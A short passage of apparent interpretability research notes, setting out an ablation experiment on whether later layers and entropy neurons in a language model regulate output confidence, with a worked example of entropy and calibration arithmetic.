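1. At a middle layer, strengthen the part of the stream that favours the leading token over its rivals, and weaken it in a separate run. In further runs, add a vector in the effective null space.
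2. Calculate the entropy and the ECE that would result without any response. To do this, hold all later heads and neurons at their original outputs and recalculate only the final normalization.
3. Let the later layers respond, and measure the entropy and the ECE again.
4. Repeat the third step with the entropy neurons held at their original activations.

Suppose a disturbance would raise the entropy by 0.30 nats if the later layers did not respond, but raises it by only 0.06 when they do. The later layers have then removed 80% of the increase. If the entropy rises by 0.21 nats with the entropy neurons held fixed, the other components remove 30% and the entropy neurons account for the other 50 percentage points. A regulator should remove a similar share of the change when a disturbance lowers the entropy, and the ECE should recover too.

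This would still not show whether one component takes over from another, because neurons in the same layer cannot respond to each other. A researcher would have to disable a component that acts earlier than the one expected to respond. The opposing pair that Gurnee and colleagues found in a replica of GPT-2 Medium would suit this test well. A neuron in layer 22 lowers the entropy, and neuron 945 in layer 23 raises it. Holding the layer 22 neuron at an unusually low activation should raise the entropy, and if neuron 945 helps keep confidence near a set point, its activation should then fall.

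Neuron 945's activation might also fall because it reads the layer 22 neuron's output directly. To find out, the researcher could keep the layer 22 neuron's activation low but restore the entropy in another way before neuron 945 reads the residual stream. Neuron 945 should then return to its usual activation only if it responds to confidence.
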